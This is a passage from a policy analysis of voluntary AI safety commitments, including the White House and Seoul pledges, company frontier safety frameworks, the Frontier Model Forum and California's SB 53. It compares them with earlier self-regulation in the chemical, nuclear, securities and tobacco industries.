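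Like the Frontier Model Forum, the European drafters needed companies to agree. The expert group needed their consensus, the code's drafters needed their signatures, and the Forum needs its members to stay. This explains the common pattern better than the source of the money does. It also fits the expert group's June recommendations, which were firmer and did not ask companies to sign up to anything.

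The public texts were easier to check. The code's drafters published three drafts under their own names, which allowed members of Parliament to protest against the third while it could still change. The expert group published one draft, after the red lines had been removed, and only a leak revealed the earlier wording. The Forum publishes no drafts. Publication may have helped repair the code, but it did not save the rule on other people's datasets, which was dropped after the last public draft.

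Published drafts give the date of a change but not its author. Only leaked lobbying papers connected Google and Microsoft with the discrimination clause, and only the testimony of Metzinger and Pachl connected industry with the missing red lines. The names of the 13 experts show who was formally responsible but not whose request they accepted. Minutes of the developers' workshops and a published reply to each written comment would have supplied most of this information.

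The public texts also differ from the industry ones in who can act on them. The final code requires developers of the most advanced models to have independent evaluators test those models, except where a model is as safe as one already assessed or where the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. These exceptions let developers avoid independent testing, but only if they meet a stated condition. Since August 2026 the Commission can ask for proof that they have met it, whereas nobody can demand proof under the Forum's "where appropriate" wording.

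## Whether companies did what their commitments said

Nobody can require a company to prove that it kept a voluntary pledge, so outsiders have to judge from what it publishes. Researchers have done this for the promises companies made to the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit in 2024.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them that September, and Apple in July 2024. The commitments included red-teaming, which means attacking their own models in search of dangerous behaviour. The companies also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that hold what a model has learned.

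*Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) describes the commitments as only a first step towards binding obligations. Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it covered only those more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4. It did not apply if a company released a new model slightly weaker than the best one available.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all 16 signatories. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase from the text. For example, the commitment on societal risks became four questions, including whether the company takes steps to protect children. For each of the 480 company-question pairs, two researchers separately looked for evidence in the company's own publications up to the end of 2024. They agreed on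 363 pairs, about 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the early signers' businesses better.

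Early signers were also nearly all members of the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's six members averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Inflection, the only early signer outside the Forum, scored 37%, so membership may matter more than the signing date, though one company is too little evidence to be sure. About three percentage points of the members' 33-point lead come from a credit for belonging to a body that shares information about risks. Seven companies received it, mostly because they were in the Forum, but the Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement three months after the audit's cut-off.

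A score of zero means only that the researchers found too little public evidence. A company that did the work without publishing it gets the same score as one that did nothing, and only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Companies may have good reason to keep their security measures private. Still, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each earned two of the three points for protecting model weights, so a company can evidently disclose something about its security without helping thieves.

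The audit can also overstate compliance. Where the wording was vague, Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step. Meta earned the point on child safety for working with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The audit would not show whether a company's staff ignored a good policy it had published.

The scores also do not measure whether the pledges changed anything. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which any seller would do without a pledge. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report after six months, partly to clarify which actions they would not have taken otherwise.

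### Did clearer wording go with better scores?

If vague wording leads to weak conduct, the more precise commitments should have scored higher. The table compares the audit's average for each commitment with a rating of its precision on the scale that Abbott and colleagues devised for treaties. The precision ratings are illustrative and based only on the wording. The commitments hardly differ on the scale's other two dimensions, because no law backed any of them and no outsider had authority to interpret them.

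| Commitment | Precision | Reason for the rating | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made images and sound | High | Defines the content, the exceptions and a detection tool | 92% |
| Reporting on models publicly | High | A report for each major release, with listed contents | 64% |
| Rewarding outsiders who find flaws | High | Bounties, contests or prizes, which are easy to check | 34% |
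| Red-teaming | Medium | Lists the risks to test, but not how much testing is enough | 35% |
| Protecting model weights | Medium | Names specific measures, but also an "appropriately secure" environment | 23% |
| Research on societal risks | Low | Companies "commit generally" to broad aims | 55% |
| Sharing information | Low | Companies "work toward" sharing | 53% |
| Using AI for society's greatest challenges | Low | Any support for research would do | 35% |

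(Wang and colleagues also give 17% for model weights, because they scored Palantir differently in two parts of the article.)

Companies averaged 63% on the three most precise commitments, 29% on the two in the middle and 48% on the three vaguest. But the 63% depends on the commitment to mark images and sound, on which 14 companies got the full score, many of them because they make no models that produce either. Without that commitment, the precise group averages 49%, almost the same as the vague one. It would drop to 40% if a stricter reader also moved the protection of model weights from medium to high precision.

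Commitments with clearer wording did not reliably score better, but eight commitments are too few to show much either way. The correlation between the clarity and score rankings is about 0.16, where 1 would be a perfect match. With so few items, it would have to exceed about 0.7 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The scoring also favours vague promises, because almost any activity satisfies them, and penalises precise promises about things that companies prefer to keep secret.

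### The Seoul commitments

Governments asked for more specific commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. According to Freshfields' summary of the text, each company agreed to publish a framework setting out the thresholds at which it considered a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The thresholds were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Sixteen companies signed at first and four more joined later.

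Companies had already given reason to doubt that they would follow through. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of them had not given the British institute pre-release access by late April 2024.

Twelve of the 20 signatories have published a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind days before the Seoul summit, so the pledge did not cause those three. The other nine came after the pledge, most of them around the February 2025 deadline. This is fairly good evidence that a voluntary pledge with a deadline can get companies to at least publish a document.

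METR lists 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu as signatories without a framework. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's document was about AI on its devices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to June 2026, found that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had still published no framework about 16 months after the deadline.

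Some companies also published frameworks that lacked part of the promised content. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records that nine of the twelve frameworks gave conditions for halting deployment and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only six, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had both. Cohere's had neither. On this count, fewer than a third of the signatories had put both halves of the main Seoul promise into a framework.

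### What graders made of the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve documents for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI companies' risk management. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

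The scores are low, but the baseline is demanding, and Stelling and colleagues accept that a young industry may naturally fall short of standards with decades of practice behind them. They therefore also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best practice among the twelve companies on each criterion.

Their results help to test whether scientific uncertainty explains the soft wording, since uncertainty should affect thresholds more than procedures. Risk analysis was weak everywhere, and even the best practices combined reached only 39%. On governance, where companies can copy banks and nuclear operators, the best practices combined reached 75%, but the median was only 20%. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, although appointing an auditor requires no scientific discovery, and the median score for having a senior risk officer was also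 zero.

The grades apply to documents, which may understate or overstate what a company does. A quarter of the best scores on individual criteria came from companies outside the five leading developers. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises when nobody presses them to follow through.

The Future of Life Institute had seven outside experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators, covering conduct as well as documents. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and one indicator is whether a company's people endorsed the call for a ban on superintelligence that the institute promoted, so the grades partly reflect its own views. Its factual findings are easier to check. For instance, it reports that OpenAI completed some outside testing only after a period of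 broad use inside the company.

### Promises that companies rewrote

Companies can change their frameworks whenever they like. Google DeepMind and xAI changed theirs during Stelling and colleagues' research, which let the researchers compare the old and new wording.

| Company and subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, AI that speeds up AI research | Acceleration to, for example, twice the 2020–2024 rate | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
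| Google DeepMind, its arguments that a model is safe | "will be updated" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind, oversight | Three named councils | "appropriate governance function" |
| xAI, outside testing of safeguards | A commitment to it | Outside testers "may" receive unredacted documents |
| xAI, warning law enforcement | "immediately" | "we may notify" |

All five changes made the text less binding or less precise, and Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for them. Google DeepMind promised less about some risks but extended its framework to cover manipulation and models that pursue their own goals. A company may have changed a threshold because it learned that the old one did not work, but without a published reason, outsiders cannot tell whether that happened or the company was backing away from its commitment.

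Anthropic did publish its reasons when it made a larger change to its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that language and turned some of the strictest safeguards, such as protecting model weights against hackers working for states, into recommendations for the whole industry.

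Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for easing its AI safety restrictions. Its tests could not establish whether a model had passed a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and one company could not meet the highest requirements alone. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

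Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many readers thought. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund report that the policy's 2023 text let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", but the second version allowed this whenever a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is less binding than its predecessors but in some ways easier to check. Anthropic now promises to report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some that it uses only internally. It kept its existing safeguards and promised to try to match a competitor's better ones at similar cost. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to prefer an honest policy to one that the company would not follow. They point out that Anthropic still sets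 its own goals and judges its own progress, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the extra reporting. The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought the company had broken its word.

The policy had apparently influenced Anthropic's conduct before that. The company says it built filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons in order to meet its own standard, and it switched on the stricter safeguards in May 2025. The filters exist, but only Anthropic can say whether it would have built them without the policy.

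By mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute had concluded that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Six months earlier, METR had still found halting conditions in the current frameworks of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The findings probably differ because METR recorded whether a condition existed, while the institute's reviewers judged how much it would constrain the company.

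Each company weakened its own text without needing the approval of a membership-funded body, and Anthropic gave competition as its reason. A joint promise could in principle remove that reason. All four companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but nothing on its publications list appears to be a joint promise to hold back a model. In a 2025 report that Stelling and colleagues cite, the Forum noted that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a developer whose competitors had weaker safeguards. Antitrust law may explain some of the Forum's caution.

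### What the Frontier Model Forum produced

The Frontier Model Forum's five technical reports explain how to carry out the parts of a framework, such as testing a model's abilities, choosing safeguards and using outside assessors. They may well help a company that wants to do this properly, but judging by their titles, none of the publications the Forum lists covers whether its members follow the advice.

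The information-sharing agreement is closer to conduct. In July 2023 the companies promised the White House that they would set up or join a forum for sharing information, and the founders of the Frontier Model Forum announced its creation within days. Its members signed the agreement 20 months later, in March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page, they can warn one another about, for example, "jailbreaks" (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) or a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

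The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had "successfully shared" such information, including collections of jailbreaks, and that this had helped them improve their safety measures. The Forum had also used the arrangement to write guidance on questions that could serve both legitimate research and an attack, and it planned to invite other frontier developers to take part.

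The Future of Life Institute points out that the update did not identify which firms had shared information or what types of incident it concerned. Keeping the contents secret is reasonable, since people could use a published jailbreak. The Forum could still publish how many items its members shared, how many members contributed, and how long a typical warning took to reach the others. Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell whether members share information often or only occasionally.

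The same difficulty affects the Frontier Model Forum's rule that a new member's safety reviews must be able to delay or suspend a release. The company gives the evidence to the Forum, not to the public, and a company whose reviews had never delayed a release could still qualify. By METR's count, all six companies that were members in 2025 had conditions for halting deployment in their frameworks, compared with three of the six non-members that had published frameworks. Membership therefore goes with firmer wording on this point, although the companies may have written those clauses for other reasons.

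Outsiders occasionally see a developer restrict a model's release. The Future of Life Institute describes Anthropic's Mythos, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in software, as one of the systems that companies judged too consequential to release without strong restrictions. Anthropic's February policy, version 3.0, had dropped its references to cyber operations, so the decision does not seem to have followed from a threshold in the policy, and the company did more than the policy required. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, and within days the US Commerce Department used export controls to stop it temporarily.

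### From voluntary framework to California law

Voluntary texts sometimes become legal duties. When the companies signed in Seoul, Yoshua Bengio told Tech Monitor that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany their pledge. In September 2025 California adopted Senate Bill 53, which requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for catastrophic risks. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

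The law covers much the same ground as the frameworks companies were already publishing, including thresholds for dangerous abilities. Anthropic says the principles behind these voluntary standards helped inform SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU code. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but Williams and Freund also describe the company frameworks as a foundation for these laws. The frameworks gave legislators a working format, and companies that had published one could not easily argue that writing one was impossible.

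SB 53 holds companies largely to their own words, so softer wording can weaken the law. Suppose xAI learns that someone has used its model to plan an attack, and tells the police three weeks later. Under the February 2025 wording, it would have broken its promise to notify them "immediately". Under the August wording, "we may notify", it would not have, although the law's separate duty to report incidents might still apply. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company's lawyers now have a financial reason to prefer "may", whether or not that was why xAI changed its text.

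Anthropic has also published a compliance framework to meet its legal obligations, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. This makes it easier to see which promises Anthropic regards as legal duties. It also allows the company to change the better-known policy without changing the framework.

SB 53 is firmer than the voluntary commitments where it sets its own rules. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of incidents, whereas SB 53 sets deadlines for reporting them. The law also requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which addresses the complaint about unexplained revisions. The soft wording of company commitments evidently did not stop legislators from setting stricter procedural rules.

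Whether those texts prepared the law or limited it also depends on what the law is compared with. SB 53 is a clear gain over having no statute, but it is milder than SB 1047, the California bill that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta opposed in 2024 and the governor vetoed. OpenAI had objected to SB 1047's outside evaluations and incident reporting. SB 53 kept the reporting but does not require an outside audit. Anthropic, which had cautiously supported the final version of SB 1047, endorsed SB 53.

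There is some evidence that companies used voluntary arrangements to argue against further rules. OpenAI wrote to California's governor, urging the state not to duplicate the safety frameworks that the federal government was already advancing. California passed SB 53 anyway, so this attempt at pre-emption failed, at least in part. The industry's organised opposition came from trade associations such as TechNet, which represents Google, not from the Frontier Model Forum. Companies' positions have changed since then. In 2026 OpenAI joined Anthropic in endorsing a frontier safety bill in Illinois, while a trade association that includes Google and Meta opposed it.

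California could have kept the companies' format and set a minimum for its contents, as the EU code does. The code requires measurable thresholds, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. SB 53 requires a company only to describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds. A developer that writes "substantially accelerating from historical rates" has met that requirement, even though nobody outside the company could determine when a model had crossed that threshold.

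## What self-regulation achieved in earlier industries

California's law on company frameworks is too new for anyone to have measured its effects, but researchers and courts have examined what companies did under earlier self-regulation in other industries. Chemical manufacturers, nuclear operators, stockbrokers and cigarette companies all paid for bodies that wrote rules or made promises on their behalf.

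### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In December 1984 gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killing thousands of people and damaging the reputation of the whole chemical industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that favourable opinions of the industry in the United States fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and that only people living near a plant distinguished between companies. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade association, launched Responsible Care, a code that every member had to adopt. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes it as a response to negative public opinion. By 2000, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, chemical industries in 45 countries had their own versions.

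Responsible Care consisted of ten principles and more than 100 management practices. The code required members to have certain procedures but set no limit on pollution. It called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less office paper. Many frontier AI frameworks similarly require the company to have a threshold but let it decide where the threshold lies.

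Each member graded its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it never did. One of its board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox attribute part of this restraint to antitrust law, which limits how far competitors can punish one another.

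The American government has collected factories' reports of their toxic releases since 1987. King and Lenox used these reports to follow 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, until 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated normal emissions for a plant of each size and type, and counted a plant as dirty for its kind if it emitted more. Only about 130 companies were members in 1990, but they were large and owned roughly a third of the plants.

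Large and well-known companies, and those with dirty plants, were more likely to be members. This fits adverse selection, although King and Lenox found no sign that clean companies were leaving or dirty ones were rushing to join. After 1990, companies outside the programme cut their emissions at a yearly rate about 11 percentage points higher than in the late 1980s, while the rate for members rose by only about 2 points.

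King and Lenox also compared each member with similar plants elsewhere, and again members improved more slowly. The gap was not statistically significant after they controlled for lasting differences between companies, but that test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real difference. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than others, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, and King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped by drawing public attention to companies outside it.

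### Correcting for which companies joined

A simple comparison of members with non-members understates the programme's effect if companies join because they find it hard to clean up and want help, and overstates it if they join when they are about to clean up anyway.

In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) looked for reasons to join Responsible Care that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. An earlier draft uses the chemical company Dow as an example. Local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, which would also enrol its Louisiana plant, but that pressure would not directly change the Louisiana plant's emissions. If plants enrolled for such reasons do no better than others, the programme probably isn't helping them.

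Across 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, those owned by Responsible Care members emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the difference equals nearly four years of progress. The exact figure is uncertain, because an earlier draft of the study, with fewer plants, found no average effect in most tests and an increase of 7–9% in a few. The method also assumes that what a company's engineers learn at one plant does not affect pollution at its other plants. But neither version found that Responsible Care reduced pollution on average.

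The same researchers found a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which would still save $180 million a year. They also estimated that accidents related to production safety or breaches of the code fell by 5.75 per 100 plants. That is more than the estimated fall in all accidents, which is possible only if other accidents increased, so the sizes are rough, but all three estimates are reductions.

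The difference is probably due to who bears the harm. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment, injures its staff and stops production, whereas routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. Members could all benefit from sharing ways to prevent explosions, so penalties were unnecessary. If so, a code without sanctions can work where members already want the result and lack only the knowledge to achieve it.

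In *Development of Communitarian Regulation in the Chemical Industry*, Rees (1997) called Responsible Care the leading example of environmental regulation by an industry association. Drawing partly on his work, King and Lenox describe thousands of meetings a year at which good performers could identify, embarrass and help the laggards. Gunningham and Rees (1997) argued that theorists had dismissed self-regulation too early and that a shared "industrial morality" can sometimes control companies. The accident figures fit this more favourable account of Responsible Care, but the pollution figures do not.

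Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to the others after Bhopal, and less after Responsible Care began. The programme therefore seems to have protected the industry's reputation during years when researchers could find no reduction in its members' pollution. This is close to decoupling, although investors had some reason to feel reassured if accidents were becoming rarer.

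### What outside auditors changed

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs penalties from "informed outsiders". The industry partly accepted the criticism. Terry Yosie of the renamed industry association, the American Chemistry Council, said in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that outsiders would verify a new security programme.

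Government rules covered 13% of the practices in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary code, in 1988 and 75% in 2002, according to the working paper *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). The code had not prevented binding law, and by 2002 only a quarter of its practices went beyond what the law required. From 2005 the industry association required every member to hire an accredited firm to audit its headquarters and plants, and to renew its certificate every three years.

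The published version of the study, by Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no statistically detectable effect on emissions. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* also found no significant effect on accidents at 1,460 plants between 1995 and 2010.

The auditors' task probably explains much of this. They certified that a company had a system for setting goals and checking progress but did not set the goals, so a company with modest goals and tidy records could pass. Members also had less left to improve, because the law already covered most of the practices.

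King was more hopeful. In Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he wrote that the industry had changed the programme's leadership, added outside checks and designed a way to discipline members. He also wrote that participants had become more likely to have systems that reduced toxic waste. The later studies had several more years of post-reform data and did not find an improvement in emissions.

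Certification has a better record in environmental management. ISO 14001, the international standard in that field, also certifies a company's procedures. Of the studies that Vidovic and colleagues reviewed in 2013, the two most systematic found that certified plants cut pollution more than others did. Another study found no such link. ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, uses the same template, so it may share both the benefits and the weakness.

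### Nuclear power: inspection by peers

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Before the end of the year, American nuclear operators set up and funded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every operator joined. Another accident anywhere could have closed them all. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) takes its title from INPO's founding chairman, who said that after Three Mile Island each operator was "a hostage of each other licensee".

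Devanney, an engineer who writes a pro-nuclear blog, adds a financial motive. Under the Price-Anderson Act, all operators contribute to the damages if one reactor has a serious accident. But in 1979 the charge was at most $5 million per reactor, so fear of losing public and political support was probably the stronger motive.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects each nuclear plant roughly every two years. A team of experienced staff, some of them on loan from other operators, spends about two weeks at the plant. They watch people work in the control room, examine maintenance and training, and compare what they see with INPO's standards. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5, and shares the rating with the company's executives but not the public. The chief executives of all the operators also learn one another's ratings at a private annual meeting, which is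 unpleasant for those whose plants rate poorly.

A bad INPO rating also costs an operator money, because the operators' mutual insurance company considers ratings when it sets premiums. Devanney writes that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance. An operator that disliked its inspectors therefore could not leave INPO as easily as a company can leave the Frontier Model Forum.

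Confidentiality makes the inspections franker, because staff can admit mistakes without publicity. It also prevents outsiders from checking whether INPO is too lenient with its members. That matters less than it would elsewhere, because the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", has its own inspectors at the plants and can close them. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice shown the NRC its private assessment of a plant, and that one of these cases ended in a shutdown order.

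At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure from INPO succeeded only once the NRC had closed the plant and the closure was costing its owner, Philadelphia Electric, money. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little result. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the shutdown after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told Philadelphia Electric that its senior management was failing. The company's top executives left within months, and the plant reopened in 1989.

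The performance of American nuclear plants improved after 1979. The average reactor shut down automatically because of a fault more than seven times per year of operation in 1980 and about once in the mid-1990s. Plants produced 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88% in 2000. Rees, who based his book on well over one hundred interviews, credits the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) with much of the change.

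Nobody can say how much the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) improved reactor safety, because there is no control group. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in their draft that almost every company in a concentrated industry tends to join a programme at the same time, which makes its effect difficult to measure. Safety could also have improved because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and because operators earn more when a reactor runs without interruption. INPO has missed serious problems too. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through almost the whole thickness of the reactor's steel lid, which neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed in time.

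The two organisations remain close. They jointly prepared the NRC's *Eighth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2019), the American submission to an international review. Their closeness helps them share information, but it also gives critics of regulatory capture a reason to scrutinise the relationship.

### Securities: industry money under state control

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the model for the AI authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. More than 3,000 brokerage firms pay for it through fees. It writes rules for brokers, examines firms, fines them and can ban people from the industry. In a typical recent year it barred a couple of hundred people and expelled a few firms.

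FINRA is membership-funded by the definition used for AI bodies, but its members do not control it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve most of FINRA's rules and can change them. It also inspects FINRA and hears appeals against its penalties. People from outside the industry outnumber those from member firms on FINRA's board. A broker who dislikes a rule can lobby against it, but cannot stay in business without paying dues.

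FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, shows why supervision of self-regulators matters. The association owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded on it. Share prices then moved in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that for 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares, dealers almost never quoted a price in odd eighths. Avoiding odd eighths kept the gap between the buying and selling price at 25 cents or more, when it could have been 12.5 cents. An investor who bought and then sold 1,000 shares lost at least $250 to the gap instead of $125.

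The association had rules against such conduct but had not enforced them. After an investigation, the SEC censured it in 1996 and found that dealers had too much influence over it. The association agreed to spend an extra $100 million over five years on enforcement and to separate its regulatory work from the market. Its members funded it both before and after the scandal, and the reform came from the SEC, which had the power to compel it.

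State supervision has limits as well. Bernard Madoff's brokerage belonged to the association for decades, but neither the association nor the SEC uncovered his huge fraud before it collapsed in December 2008, although an outside analyst had repeatedly warned the SEC. FINRA's penalties also leave many offenders in the business. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that many who lost their jobs over it soon found new ones in the industry. Their research was possible because FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary records, whereas INPO does not publish its ratings.

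### Tobacco: a promise made for another purpose

In December 1953, after experiments had linked cigarette tar to cancer in mice, the heads of the leading American cigarette companies met in New York and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. On 4 January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business", promised to cooperate with public health officials, and announced a joint research committee under an independent scientist. The committee later became the Council for Tobacco Research.

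The Frank Statement would compare fairly well with other commitments on wording alone. Its signatories accepted a responsibility, named a project, committed money and promised outside scientific advice. They kept the promise in a narrow sense. The council spent close to $300 million on research over four decades, and much of that research was sound. But much of the money went to the general biology of disease, and comparatively little to whether cigarettes caused it. Company lawyers chose some of the projects.

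The research committee's purpose became clear from internal documents, which leaks and lawsuits made public in large numbers only in the 1990s. A 1978 Philip Morris memo described the committee as an industry "shield". In 1969 an executive at another company, Brown & Williamson, wrote that "doubt is our product". The council closed under the 1998 settlement between the companies and most American states. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about smoking.

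In 1964, while the government was considering warning labels, the cigarette companies also adopted an advertising code. Its outside administrator, a former governor of New Jersey, could fine a company up to $100,000. Lorillard withdrew two years later. In 1965 Congress required a mild warning on cigarette packets, but the same law barred regulators from requiring one in advertisements until 1969, a form of pre-emption the industry had sought.

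The leak of emails about the Partnership on AI was much smaller, and the emails contain nothing like the tobacco memos. But the tobacco case shows how long outsiders can misjudge a body when they rely on its publications. For forty years, only the council's funders could read the files that held the best evidence of its purpose.

The AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum manages, invites comparison with earlier industries because developers help pay for research on the dangers of their own products. There is no evidence that the fund has a hidden purpose. The useful questions are whether the companies choose the topics, whether researchers can publish unwelcome results without permission, and whether the fund supports work on the risks that would cost its backers most. The fund can answer these by publishing its contracts and the applications it rejects, with the applicants' names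 removed.

### When companies keep promises to police themselves

The four industries differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate any single condition. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) instead compares companies under the same law. It covers American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, and examines when those that had committed to regulating themselves improved their compliance.

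Short and Toffel found that plants were more likely to keep their commitments to regulate themselves when regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. A possible explanation is that inspectors keep attention on a promise after it is made, while companies that promise under threat do so mainly to end the threat. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were much less likely to keep their word. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can add to traditional enforcement but cannot replace it.

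These results come from plants that already had a regulator, so they are weak evidence of what happens without one. They are discouraging for AI in one respect. The companies that made the 2023 White House commitments did so while the government was describing binding rules as the next step, and no inspector checked on the companies afterwards.

| Case | Sanctions | Outside checks | State backing | Result |
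|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals, 1989 to early 2000s | No expulsions | None; companies graded themselves | Pollution law, but nobody enforced the code | No reduction in pollution relative to non-members; probably fewer accidents |
| Chemicals, from 2005 | Loss of certificate; a system for disciplining members | Hired auditors of management systems | As before, with more of the code already in law | No measurable effect of certification |
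| Nuclear power | Higher premiums, peer pressure, disclosure to the regulator | Staff from other plants, and government inspectors | The NRC can close a plant | Large improvement, without a comparison group |
| Securities | Fines, suspension and expulsion | The SEC inspects FINRA | Compulsory membership; the SEC approves rules | Regular penalties; serious failures, and at least one forced reform |
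| Tobacco research council | None | Scientific advisers without power over the companies | None | Decades of manufactured doubt |

The bodies with the strongest results had a state regulator behind them. The source of funding doesn't explain the difference, since members paid in every case. Outside checks alone weren't enough, because the chemical companies got auditors and their emissions did not measurably change.

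Nuclear operators and brokers were already closely regulated when they set up strong private bodies, so regulation alone may explain part of the improvement. Peach Bottom suggests that the private body still contributed, since the NRC closed the plant but INPO's criticism forced out its managers.

### How closely AI resembles these industries

| | Chemicals | Nuclear power | Securities | Tobacco | Frontier AI |
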